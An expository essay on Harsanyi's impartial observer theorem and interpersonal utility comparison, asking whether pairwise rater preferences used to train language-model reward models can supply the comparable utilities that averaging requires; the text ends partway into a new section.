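# Harsanyi's impartial observer and whether raters' pairwise comparisons can supply interpersonally comparable utilities

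## Utilities, comparisons between people, and rater data

In welfare economics, an interpersonal comparison of utility is a judgement of how one person's well-being, gain or loss compares with another's. The economist John Harsanyi based an argument for utilitarianism on such comparisons. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each member of society, and argued that this observer would rank social states by their average utility. Developers of language models face a related problem when they ask raters to label which of two model responses is better, and fit a statistical model to large numbers of these labels. Whether the labels contain the comparisons needed to average utilities depends on what utility numbers mean, first for one person and then between people.

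Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, read two responses to the same question. Response x is short and blunt, and response y is long and cautious. Ana prefers x, Ben prefers y, and the developer wants whichever response is better on average for the two of them. Their votes cancel, so to break the tie the developer must know whether Ana would lose more by getting y instead of x than Ben would lose by getting x instead of y. The developer needs to measure both losses in a common unit, but doesn't need to know which rater is happier in general.

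### Utility for one person

A utility function assigns a number to each thing a person might get. Economists call the function ordinal when its numbers record only the person's order of preference. If Ana ranks response x above y, and y above z, then the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2, 1. Any increasing transformation, meaning any relabelling that keeps larger numbers larger, preserves this information. Ana's step from y up to x is the same size as her step from z up to y in the first list, but much larger in the second. Since both lists are correct, it makes no sense to ask which step is bigger when utility is ordinal.

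Gambles add information about where y falls between x and z on Ana's utility scale. Suppose she can choose either y for certain or a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1, takes y when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.4, and we set the utility of z to 0 and of x to 1, then the utility of y is 0.4.

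John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this construction works for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The person can rank any two gambles (completeness), and her rankings never run in a circle (transitivity). If she prefers one gamble to a second and the second to a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good to her as the second (continuity). Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers (independence). Such a person chooses as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which economists call her von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility.

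These gambles also give utility differences a meaning in behaviour, as Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains. Take one change from A to A′ and another from B to B′. The statement that the first is the larger gain is

U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B).

Move the negative terms across and halve both sides:

½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(B′) + ½U(A).

The second line describes a choice. The person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. In Ana's case the step from y to x is worth 0.6 and the step from z to y is worth 0.4, so she should prefer an even chance of x or z to getting y outright, and anyone can offer her that choice and see. A utility function whose differences have meaning in this way is cardinal. (Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls both objected that VNM utilities express only attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected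 the objection.)

But the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Let V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The expected value of V for a gamble is a times the expected value of U, plus b, because the probabilities sum to one. So V ranks every gamble as U does, and no choice Ana could make would be evidence for one function over the other. Her preferences therefore don't determine the unit of the scale, which a sets, or its zero point, which b sets.

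Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares utilities to masses. No single number is a person's mass, because mass can be measured equally well in grams or kilograms. The comparison also helps show what VNM utilities lack, since a kilogram is the same for Ana and Ben but their utilities have no shared unit.

Suppose Ben ranks y first, then x, then z, and his gambles put x at 0.7 when z is at 0 and y at 1. Adding his utilities to Ana's gives response x a total of 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 and response y a total of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so x wins. If the developer multiplies all of Ben's numbers by 3, they still represent the same preferences, but x now gets 1 + 2.1 = 3.1 and y gets 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, so y wins. Adding 50 to each of Ben's original numbers instead would not change the winner, since both totals would rise by 50.

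### Levels and differences

The multiplier is a problem in that sum but the constant is not, because "interpersonal comparison" can mean two different things. Harsanyi imagines that he has a ticket to a Mozart concert he cannot attend, and wants to give it to one of his closest friends. He will surely consider which friend would enjoy the concert most. To do this he compares differences, meaning how much better each friend's evening would be with the ticket than without it. For this purpose, it does not matter whether the friend who gains most is already the most contented of the group or the most miserable.

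A comparison of levels is a judgement that person i in situation A is at least as well off as person j in situation B, written Uᵢ(A) ≥ Uⱼ(B). Someone who wanted to give a Mozart concert ticket to their unhappiest friend would need to compare levels, but would not need to know how much each friend likes Mozart.

Utilities are unit comparable if differences in utility can be compared between people, and level comparable if levels can. A utilitarian sum requires only unit comparability, because where each person's zero point is set doesn't affect how the sum ranks states. The same is true of the average if the number of people is fixed. Maximin ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person in each, so it requires level comparability to identify that person. Harsanyi attributes this rule to Rawls's theory of justice, but notes that Rawls later identified the worst off by their share of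 "primary goods" rather than by their utility.

Economists define these conditions precisely by listing which changes to the utility numbers preserve the information in them. A rule can be used with a given kind of information only if none of these changes can reverse its ranking. The conditions in the following table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

| Information | Permitted change to person i's utility | What can be compared between people | Average utility | Maximin |
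|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal, no comparability | aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ (own multiplier, own constant) | nothing | fails | fails |
| Cardinal, unit comparability | aUᵢ + bᵢ (shared multiplier, own constant) | differences | survives | fails |
| Cardinal, full comparability | aUᵢ + b (shared multiplier, shared constant) | differences and levels | survives | survives |
| Ordinal, level comparability | φ(Uᵢ) (one shared increasing transformation) | levels | fails | survives |

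One example shows every failure. In state s Ana has utility 0 and Ben has 5; in state t each has 3. State t has the higher total, 6 against 5, and the higher minimum, 3 against 0, so both rules pick it. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 3 gives s the higher total, 15 against 12. Subtracting 10 from Ben's original numbers leaves t with the higher total, but Ben is now the worst off in both states, at −5 in s and −7 in t, so maximin switches to s. Squaring everybody's original numbers, which is an increasing transformation as long as none is negative, gives s the higher total, 25 against 18, while maximin still picks t.

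VNM utilities on their own belong in the first row, where Arrow's impossibility result still applies. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more alternatives, no rule based on ordinal preferences can produce a ranking for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair of alternatives by people's preferences over that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, start their survey from Amartya Sen's result that replacing ordinal with cardinal utility does not remove the impossibility if comparisons between people are still excluded. We can learn a good deal about Ana and Ben from their choices between gambles, but we still can't add their utilities.

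So the developer has to meet the requirement in the second row, which is a single exchange rate between Ana's unit and Ben's. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, remark that this requirement suits someone who wishes to concede as little as possible to interpersonal comparison. Whether Ana's and Ben's choices could supply the rate is disputed. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* defends the standard view that choice behaviour is not enough to determine how the strengths of different people's preferences compare. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, hold instead that actual consumer choices contain much more information than the textbook model assumes, enough in principle to compare utility differences across people. The table cannot settle this dispute, because it only shows what follows once one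 has decided what the numbers mean.

The table needs careful reading for another reason. Which rules are permissible is usually inferred from what can be measured, but Nebel denies that this inference is automatic. One could believe that levels can be compared and still adopt a rule that ignores those comparisons because one thinks they are morally irrelevant. And if every utility doubles, the new numbers may describe the same lives in a smaller unit, or lives that are twice as good. The usual framework cannot distinguish the two, and it is not obvious that a rule should treat them alike. We think the table is still sound for present purposes, because the developer's trouble with Ben's multiplier is that tripling his numbers described no change in Ben.

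### From levels to differences

One might hope to accept comparisons of levels, which can seem the more natural kind, and stay agnostic about differences. Harsanyi argues that nobody who uses cardinal utility can do this consistently. If levels are comparable, he says, we can find situations A and A′ for person i, and B and B′ for person j, such that

Uᵢ(A) = Uⱼ(B) and Uᵢ(A′) = Uⱼ(B′).

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that i's utility gain in moving from A to A′ equals j's gain in moving from B to B′, so one of i's utility differences is comparable with one of j's. Because i's utility is cardinal, all of i's other differences are comparable with that one, and the same is true for j. All of i's differences are therefore comparable with all of j's.

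In the table's terms, if two people's levels match at two different heights, their multipliers must be equal, and so must their constants. A cardinalist who starts by comparing levels must therefore accept the third row.

The argument assumes that the matches exist. If Ben at his best is worse off than Ana at her worst, no level of his equals any level of hers, and the subtraction can't be done. Even if their ranges overlap, an exact match would be a coincidence when there are only a few outcomes. Including gambles makes matches easier to find, because a lottery between a person's best and worst outcomes can have any expected utility in between. Matches then exist if the two ranges overlap and the comparisons of level extend to gambles.

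The converse does not hold, because a cardinalist may accept comparisons of differences and reject comparisons of levels, though Harsanyi finds it hard to see why anybody would want to. An ordinalist may accept comparisons of levels but not of differences. If Ana's utility differences were comparable with Ben's, they would also be comparable with one another through his, which would make her utility cardinal. Ng (1984), in *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences*, made the stronger claim that, under some very general conditions, comparability of levels implies comparability of differences even for someone who began as an ordinalist. Jaffray (1985) disputed this in a short comment. Harsanyi's version does not depend on the outcome of this dispute because it assumes cardinal utility.

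### What raters provide

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and indicates which she prefers. When raters rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs. Each record in the data set consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Raters are not usually offered gambles, and nobody asks them how well off they are.

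Developers commonly fit these records with a Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each response a score r, and makes the probability of choosing x over y depend on the gap between the two scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The function on the right is the logistic function. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Solving for the gap gives

r(x) − r(y) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

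If 75 of 100 raters choose x, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If 90 of them choose it, the gap is ln 9, about 2.20. Only gaps enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

In practice, a neural network called the reward model computes the scores, so it can also score responses no rater has seen. Fitting adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record contributes a loss of ln(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose again that 75 of 100 raters choose x. The average loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when x leads by 1.10. It rises to 0.80 when x leads by 3, because the choices of the 25 raters who disagreed then add large losses.

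The developer next trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. To limit how much the model changes, the training also penalizes the distance between its output probabilities and those of the original model.

Whether a gap of 1.10 is a utility difference, even for a single rater, depends on what produces the variation in choices. In the example above, the variation came from different people. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth. Ana's and Ben's labels then go into the data as one choice of x over y and one of y over x. The fitted gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and it would still be 0 if Ana cared ten times as much as Ben about which response she got.

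## Harsanyi's argument, premise by premise

Harsanyi would have put the question about Ana and Ben to a third person who might turn out to be either of them. She has to weigh Ana's loss against Ben's because she could suffer either one. This turns a conflict between two people into one person's choice between gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already covers.

### From Vickrey's immigrant to Harsanyi's footnote

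The economist William Vickrey published the idea first, in one informal paragraph of a 1945 paper on measuring marginal utility. He imagined someone choosing between economies that differed in their income distributions, knowing he had an equal chance of "landing in the shoes of each member" of the one he chose. In 1960 Vickrey made the chooser an immigrant comparing several communities without knowing what he would earn in any of them. Harsanyi arrived at a similar argument independently in 1953 and stated it in two pages without symbols.

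Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs both men's versions and finds that they differ in what the chooser does not know. Vickrey's chooser is ignorant only of his income. He keeps his own tastes and his own attitude to risk, and applies them to every position he might occupy. A distribution that gives incomes x₁ to xₙ to the n members of society is for him a lottery with an equal chance of each income, and person i values it at

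(1/n)[vᵢ(x₁) + … + vᵢ(xₙ)].

Because person i's own utility function vᵢ appears in every term, the argument yields a single formula for the whole society only if everyone has the same preferences over gambles on income. Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that this condition is hard to accept, since people's attitudes to risk differ.

Vickrey's test has a deeper problem when people's tastes also differ. Suppose that in one state Ana and Ben both get the short response x, and in the other they both get the long response y. When Ana takes the test, she imagines being in her own position or Ben's. She keeps her preference for short responses in both positions, so she picks x. Ben prefers long responses and picks y by the same reasoning, so neither considers the other's tastes. Mongin doubts that a chooser who keeps his own preferences is impartial enough for his choice to count as a moral judgement.

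Harsanyi dealt with this in a footnote to a 1955 article. The observer must have an equal chance of being put in each person's place, with that person's tastes as well as their social and economic conditions. She must judge each position "in terms of the attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding this position". So when she imagines being in Ben's place, she imagines liking long responses. In his 1977 book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, Harsanyi gave the observer preferences over extended alternatives. Each is a pair (x, i), which means being person i, with i's tastes, in state x.

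The footnote made the argument far more demanding. Vickrey's chooser compares incomes using only his own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's observer has to compare getting x as someone who likes x with getting y as someone who likes y.

### Four premises

Mongin identifies four assumptions behind Harsanyi's conclusion. Any member of society may take the observer's role, and the assumptions apply to whoever does.

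The observer is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, meaning that her preferences over all lotteries whose prizes are extended alternatives meet the four conditions of VNM theory. One such lottery gives a 30 percent chance of being Ana with response x and a 70 percent chance of being Ben with response y. There is therefore a function V on extended alternatives such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of V.

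The second assumption, Equal Chance, uses the lottery Lₓ, which gives the observer probability 1/n of being each of the n people in state x. Under this assumption, she judges x morally better than y exactly when she would rather face Lₓ than Lᵧ.

Consideration of Others, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, applies to comparisons within one person's life. When the observer compares being Ana in state x with being Ana in state y, she follows Ana's own preference. She could consistently do otherwise, for example because she believes longer responses are good for Ana whatever Ana thinks, but the premise rules out such paternalism by stipulation. It doesn't constrain how she compares being Ana with being Ben.

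The last assumption, Uniform Extended Preference, is that all observers have the same extended preferences. Mongin shows that without uniformity each observer ends up with her own formula, although Harsanyi's 1977 formal exposition can give the impression that the other three premises suffice for his conclusion.

### The derivation

The observer is an expected-utility maximiser, so she values the lottery Lₓ at

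V(Lₓ) = (1/n)[V(x, 1) + … + V(x, n)].

By Equal Chance, her moral ranking of states is her ranking of these lotteries. Writing W(x) for the moral value of state x, we have

W(x) = (1/n)[V(x, 1) + … + V(x, n)].

The sum is now complete, and it uses only the observer's utility function. Its terms are added because it is an expected value, and each is multiplied by 1/n because the chances are equal.

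Consideration of Others brings in the people. Mongin states this premise only for states that are certain, and in that form it guarantees only that V(x, i) and person i's utility uᵢ(x) put the states in the same order. The derivation needs a stronger form, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, adopts: the observer also follows i's preferences between lotteries that she would face as i. V(·, i) and uᵢ are then two VNM utility functions for the same preferences. Such functions can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so

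V(x, i) = aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ.

A construction in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, shows what the two constants are. On Ana's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, response y is at 0.4, so she is indifferent between y and a lottery with a 0.4 chance of her best response and a 0.6 chance of her worst. The observer, imagining herself as Ana, must be indifferent as well, and so

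V(y, Ana) = 0.4 V(best, Ana) + 0.6 V(worst, Ana)
= 0.4 [V(best, Ana) − V(worst, Ana)] + V(worst, Ana).

Ana's multiplier, the term in square brackets, is the distance on the observer's scale between being Ana at her best and being Ana at her worst. The added constant is the value the observer gives to being Ana at her worst.

Substituting for every person gives

W(x) = (1/n)[a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)] + (1/n)[b₁ + … + bₙ].

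The second bracket is the same in every state, so it cannot affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the weighted sum of people's utilities, with the multipliers as weights.

Harsanyi's conclusion has no weights, so one more step is needed to remove them. The function aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ represents i's preferences as well as uᵢ did, so we may call it i's utility instead. W(x) is then the unweighted average of everyone's utility. But this average uses scales that the observer has set. Someone who scaled the utilities differently would describe the same moral ranking with unequal weights, so Mongin treats the equal weights as an arbitrary feature of the formula.

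The premises require only that the multipliers be positive. For any positive numbers a₁ to aₙ, we can define V(x, i) as aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ and let an observer value every lottery by its expected V. She is rational by construction, and she agrees with each person about that person's own life. Equal Chance then turns her preferences into a moral ranking. Adding Uniform Extended Preference would require all observers to use the same V, but it would not determine which one. The people's own gambles can't determine the multipliers either, because those gambles fixed only uᵢ. The multipliers come only from the observer's ranking of being one person against being another.

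### Two observers and the same two raters

Ana's utilities are still 1 for x and 0.4 for y, and Ben's are 0.7 for x and 1 for y, with zero at the response that both like least. Two outsiders, Carla and Dev, now take the observer's role, and each assigns 0 to the worst extended alternative and 1 to the best.

Carla would rather be Ana than Ben, but she thinks the choice of response matters equally in the two lives. Her scale runs from 0.4 to 1 for Ana and from 0 to 0.6 for Ben, so the distance from the worst response to the best is 0.6 for each. Dev thinks Ben has much more at stake, perhaps because Ben will act on the advice and Ana is only curious. His scale runs from 0.5 to 0.8 for Ana and from 0 to 1 for Ben.

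| Observer | Ana with x | Ana with y | Ben with x | Ben with y | Average for x | Average for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Dev | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Carla chooses x and Dev chooses y, even though both give themselves an even chance of being Ana or Ben. Both also agree with Ana about every gamble in her life and with Ben about every gamble in his.

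Switching from x to y lowers Ana's utility by 0.6 on her own scale and raises Ben's by 0.3 on his. An observer therefore prefers x whenever 0.6 times Ana's multiplier exceeds 0.3 times Ben's, that is, whenever Ben's multiplier is less than twice Ana's. Carla's multipliers are equal, so she prefers x. Dev's multiplier for Ben is more than three times his multiplier for Ana, so he prefers y. The levels don't affect the choice, so Carla could come to think Ben's life more enviable than Ana's without changing her multipliers, and she would still choose x.

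Ana's and Ben's choices cannot show which observer has the right multipliers. But Carla and Dev would themselves choose differently between two lotteries whose prizes are lives, with Carla taking Lₓ and Dev taking Lᵧ.

The 1955 article also contains Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which reaches a similar formula without an observer or a lottery over identities. It assumes that each person's ranking of prospects and the social ranking both satisfy expected utility theory, and that a prospect at least as good for everyone and better for someone is socially better. The social ranking must then follow a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities. But the weights only describe an existing social ranking, and, as Mononen points out in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, they cannot be separated from the utilities they multiply. Doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves the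 social ranking unchanged. Mononen notes that the usual remedy has been to introduce extended lotteries like those the impartial observer faces. Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, yields them, or does neither; Gustafsson and Kowalczyk hold that it does neither. A developer with no social ranking to start from would learn from the theorem that she should add people's weighted utilities, but not which weights to use.

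### From ignorance to equal chances

Harsanyi said little in defence of Equal Chance. In 1953 he held that a judgement is impartial when the person making it is completely ignorant of her own future position, and that she is in this state when she has the same chance of being in any position. We make the same move from ignorance to equal chances under Laplace's older principle of insufficient reason, when we treat possibilities as equally likely because we have no reason to think one more likely than another.

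The principle's results depend on how one lists the possibilities, which is a familiar difficulty. Suppose that 75 of 100 raters share Ana's taste for short responses and the other 25 share Ben's tastes. An observer who gives each rater equal probability has a 75 percent chance of liking short responses, but one who gives each of the two kinds of taste equal probability has a 50 percent chance. Harsanyi would no doubt say that we should list people. That is sensible, but the reason seems to be that people are what matter morally, which does not follow from ignorance alone.

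John Rawls, whose theory of justice also has people choose from behind a veil of ignorance, saw no objective grounds for assuming that one has an equal chance of being anybody. He concluded that the choosers should not use probabilities at all, and had them follow maximin. His objection doesn't justify going that far. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call his grounds for rejecting probabilities spurious, because one can use probabilities without accepting Laplace's principle. An observer might have her own degrees of belief about who she will be.

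Mongin works out this middle position. Each observer assigns her own probability p(i) to being person i, and she values a state at

W(x) = p(1)V(x, 1) + … + p(n)V(x, n).

These probabilities can reverse a ranking, just as the multipliers can. If Carla's values from the table stay fixed, she ranks x above y only if she assigns a probability of more than one third to being Ana. At one quarter, x is worth 0.565 to her and y is worth 0.61.

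This creates an identification problem, because a moral ranking that favours Ben could come from either a high probability of being Ben or a high multiplier. Mongin separates the two by comparing the observer's preferences in two settings, a method Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann devised in 1963 to measure subjective probability. In one setting, each lottery has a stated chance of being each person. In the other, the observer knows what each person would get but has to supply those chances herself. Mongin requires her preferences within any single life to be the same in both settings, so any difference in how heavily a life counts must come from the chances she supplied. Comparing each life's weight in the two settings therefore yields her probabilities.

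With this construction, the weights in the formula are no longer arbitrary, because nobody can rescale Ben's utility alone without changing the probabilities. The drawback is that the weights are usually unequal and vary from one observer to the next.

A defender of Harsanyi could give up the appeal to ignorance and adopt Equal Chance as a moral requirement to treat people equally. Mongin does not think this would be a mistake, but he complains that it assumes too much of the conclusion, because the equal weights are already in the premise. The complaint is fair against anyone who claims to have derived utilitarianism from impartiality. It matters less to a developer who has already decided that every rater counts once, but she still has the problem that equal chances do not ensure equal influence. Dev gave Ana and Ben the same chance, and Ben's stake counted for more than three times Ana's.

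### Lotteries over who one is

The observer faces both the imaginary risk of being born as Ana or as Ben and the real risk that Ana or Ben would face in life. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call the first "accidents of birth" and the second "life chances", and they question Harsanyi's assumption that the observer should treat the two alike.

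Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only available concert ticket. The observer is indifferent between being Ana with the ticket and being Ben with it, and between being Ana without it and being Ben without it. She values having the ticket at 1 and going without at 0. If the organisers give the ticket to Ana, the observer has an even chance of being the person who gets it, so the policy is worth 0.5. If they toss a coin, she has an even chance of getting the ticket whoever she is, so the policy is also worth 0.5. Yet many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives both Ana and Ben a chance. Peter Diamond raised this objection against the aggregation theorem in 1967. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that he doubted whether randomizing promotes fairness, and that a coin toss would be unnecessary anyway because the great lottery of life has already given every child an equal chance of being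 each individual.

A less familiar worry concerns attitudes to risk. If the observer is certain to face the coin toss, either as Ana, who takes risks easily, or as Ben, who hates risk, it seems reasonable for her to prefer facing it as Ana. But under Harsanyi's formula the toss is worth 0.5 in either life, so she has to be indifferent.

Grant and colleagues keep Consideration of Others but weaken the independence condition, so that it applies to each chooser only for the lotteries that this chooser faces. Ana and Ben satisfy it for real outcomes, and the observer satisfies it for identities. The authors also assume that whenever one person prefers one lottery over outcomes to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. They prove that the observer's valuation must then take the form

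V(z, ℓ) = z₁φ₁(U₁(ℓ)) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ(ℓ)),

where zᵢ is the probability of being person i, Uᵢ(ℓ) is i's expected utility from the outcome lottery ℓ, and φᵢ is some increasing function. They call this generalized utilitarianism. Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which every φᵢ is a straight line, with slope aᵢ and intercept bᵢ.

If the functions are curved, the observer can care whether Ana gets the ticket outright or they toss a coin for it. Let φ be the square root for both people. Giving Ana the ticket outright is worth ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, while the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5 and is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Grant and colleagues show that the functions are concave, like the square root, exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If the functions may also differ in shape from person to person, she can prefer to face a risk as Ana rather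 than as the other person. Concern for people's attitudes to risk can conflict with concern for fairness. If everybody strongly dislikes real risks and the observer hardly minds the imaginary one, she may prefer a society in which people's fates are settled at birth.

The lines are straight again if the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of risk. Harsanyi never stated this indifference as a separate premise. It comes from his independence condition, which covers every mixture of extended lotteries, including those that mix identities with outcomes.

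Another of their examples shows how much this assumption excludes. Suppose the good is divisible, and the observer is indifferent between being Ana and being Ben whenever they have equal shares. Ana values a half chance of the whole good the same as half of it for certain, but Ben values that gamble the same as only a third for certain. If the observer follows each person's preferences, she must prefer to face the gamble as Ana, because she would rather have a half than a third. But on Harsanyi's formula, the gamble is worth the average of having everything and having nothing. The observer values each of those outcomes equally in the two lives, so the formula requires her to be indifferent between facing the gamble as Ana and as Ben, which contradicts her preference.

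Harsanyi would have to tell the observer that her comparisons at intermediate shares were mistaken, because once she had matched Ana's and Ben's lives at both ends of the scale, their own preferences over gambles determined every comparison in between. He relied on the same inference when he argued from comparable utility levels to comparable utility differences. It holds only if the observer's values are a linear function of each person's VNM utility.

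In Harsanyi's defence, an expected-utility maximiser cares about the final probability of each prize, and if she prefers one route to a prize over another, we have probably left something out of the description of the prize. Grant and colleagues mention that the philosopher John Broome handles fairness this way, by including the means of allocation in the outcome, so that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over. This reconciles expected utility theory with the ticket example, but it helps less with the observer who would rather face a risk as Ana, because the observer's reason concerns Ana's attitude to the risk, not how the ticket was allocated.

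If the functions curve, the developer would need to learn a whole curve for each rater, not just an exchange rate between Ana's unit and Ben's. Even when both responses are certain, the observer compares φ(u) for Ana with φ(u) for Ben, so how much a further unit counts depends on how much utility the person already has.

### What the numbers measure

If every premise holds, the observer ranks states by a sum of VNM utilities, whereas classical utilitarians wanted to rank them by a sum of well-being. Amartya Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in 1991 argued that Harsanyi had not shown the two to be the same.

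Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which VNM utility differs from well-being. Let each person's VNM utility be the square root of her well-being. In one outcome, two people have five units of well-being each. In another, one person has ten and the other has none. Total well-being is ten in both, but the sum of utilities is about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Someone who ranks outcomes by this sum is a prioritarian, meaning she gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. She satisfies Harsanyi's premises as fully as a utilitarian does.

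The square root also describes an attitude to risk, since a person with this utility function would refuse to gamble her well-being on double or nothing at even odds. Harsanyi's formula leads to utilitarianism only if we add that a prospect is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight, because it makes such a gamble exactly as good for her as keeping what she has.

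Harsanyi's published replies did not answer Sen's objection. He complained that Sen would have us maximise a sum of VNM utilities while carefully disguising the fact that we were utilitarians. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi did not grasp the objection, but argues that he was right not to, because it has less substance than Sen supposed.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no single quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, and perhaps in clear cases that one improvement was larger than another, but their usage didn't fix the exact spacing between levels of well-being. She compares the word "big" as applied to cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but one that is "twice as big" might have twice the side length, face area or volume. Choosing side length makes the word more precise without contradicting earlier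 usage. On her account, Harsanyi made "well-being" more precise by tying its spacing to VNM utility, and then showed that the utilitarian claim, read this way, follows from his premises. If Greaves is right, Sen was asking Harsanyi to match a quantity that nobody had yet defined.

This defence depends on there being no other measure with as good a claim to the word. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several candidates, including one that counts just-noticeable steps of pleasure and one based on how many years in one state are as good as a year in another. Most of them rely on controversial assumptions. The years method, for instance, assumes that well-being adds up over time. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe a more neutral method, which builds the scale from direct rankings of changes, such as the judgement that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from C to D. If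 people can make such judgements reliably, without thinking about gambles, then Sen has his independent quantity, and it is still open whether VNM utility agrees with it. Greaves has shown that Harsanyi's usage is permissible, but it is less clear that it is the only reasonable one.

Greaves also accepts a second criticism, which she sets aside for the rest of her paper. Even if VNM utility correctly measures well-being within each life, Harsanyi has shown at most that overall good is a weighted sum of well-being, and his premises don't determine the weights. Tying "well-being" to VNM utility settles how far apart x and y are for Ana relative to other outcomes for Ana, and likewise for Ben, but Carla and Dev already agreed about those comparisons.

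## Ranking being one person against being another

Carla would rather be Ana with the short response than Ben with the long one, and Dev has the opposite preference. Harsanyi thought that fully informed observers would all make such comparisons the same way. Several later critics have argued that they need not.

An extended preference is a ranking of the pairs (x, i), for every state x and every person i, where (x, i) means being person i in state x. Two responses and two raters, Ana and Ben, make four pairs and six possible comparisons between them. Two of these compare the two responses for the same rater, and Consideration of Others settles those. The other four compare being Ana with being Ben. A ranking of the pairs compares only levels, so to compare differences an observer must also rank lotteries over the pairs, as Harsanyi's observer does.

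Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, observe that such a ranking has the form of an interpersonal comparison. We can replace "Carla prefers being Ana with x to being Ben with y" with "Ana with x is better off than Ben with y" without changing the mathematics. Whether the replacement is legitimate depends on what "being Ana" means and on whether other observers would rank the pairs as Carla does.

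### Three ways of being somebody else

In 1963 Kenneth Arrow discussed judgements that one alternative is better for one person than another alternative is for somebody else, which he called "extended sympathy". Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, among others, then formalised these judgements. Mongin points out that how hard these judgements are to make depends on how much of the other person the observer has to take on.

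Sen's 1970 example involves a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu, and two states, one in which the person eats pork and one in which the person eats beef. An observer may take over only the person's position and keep her own tastes, as Vickrey's chooser did. If she eats both meats happily, neither meal troubles her. She may instead take over the person's tastes and convictions as well, and must then decide whether it is worse to eat beef as a believing Hindu or pork as a believing Muslim. Or she may try to become that person entirely, with the same parents, body and memories.

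Becoming someone else altogether may be impossible even in thought. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. A person's approximate date of birth is plausibly essential to who she is. If so, there is no possible state of affairs in which Sue is Cleopatra, and she has nothing to rank. She could ignore the attributes of Cleopatra's that she cannot possibly share, but some of them might matter to how well Cleopatra's life went. She could also treat the exercise as make-believe, like an actor, but people's preferences about stories often differ from their preferences about lives. Sue might find the story of an addict who is killed just after resolving to quit more gripping than the story of a contented accountant, and still want the accountant's life.

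Greaves and Lederman think the puzzle about identity can be solved, because philosophers already need an account of thoughts about who one is. The philosopher John Perry described noticing in a supermarket that some shopper was spilling sugar, before he realised that he was that shopper. He then learned which person in the shop he was. One standard way to represent such thoughts is to pair a possible world with a person in it, which gives the same kind of object as (x, i). Sue can also have preferences about being Cleopatra while knowing that she isn't, just as someone who knows she will never recover from an illness can still prefer to be well.

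This reply shows that extended preferences make sense, but not that they track well-being. Adler gives the example of an observer who believes wrongdoers should go to prison. On moral grounds, he might prefer being an offender who is jailed to being one who escapes, even though the jailed offender is probably worse off.

### One psychological law for everyone

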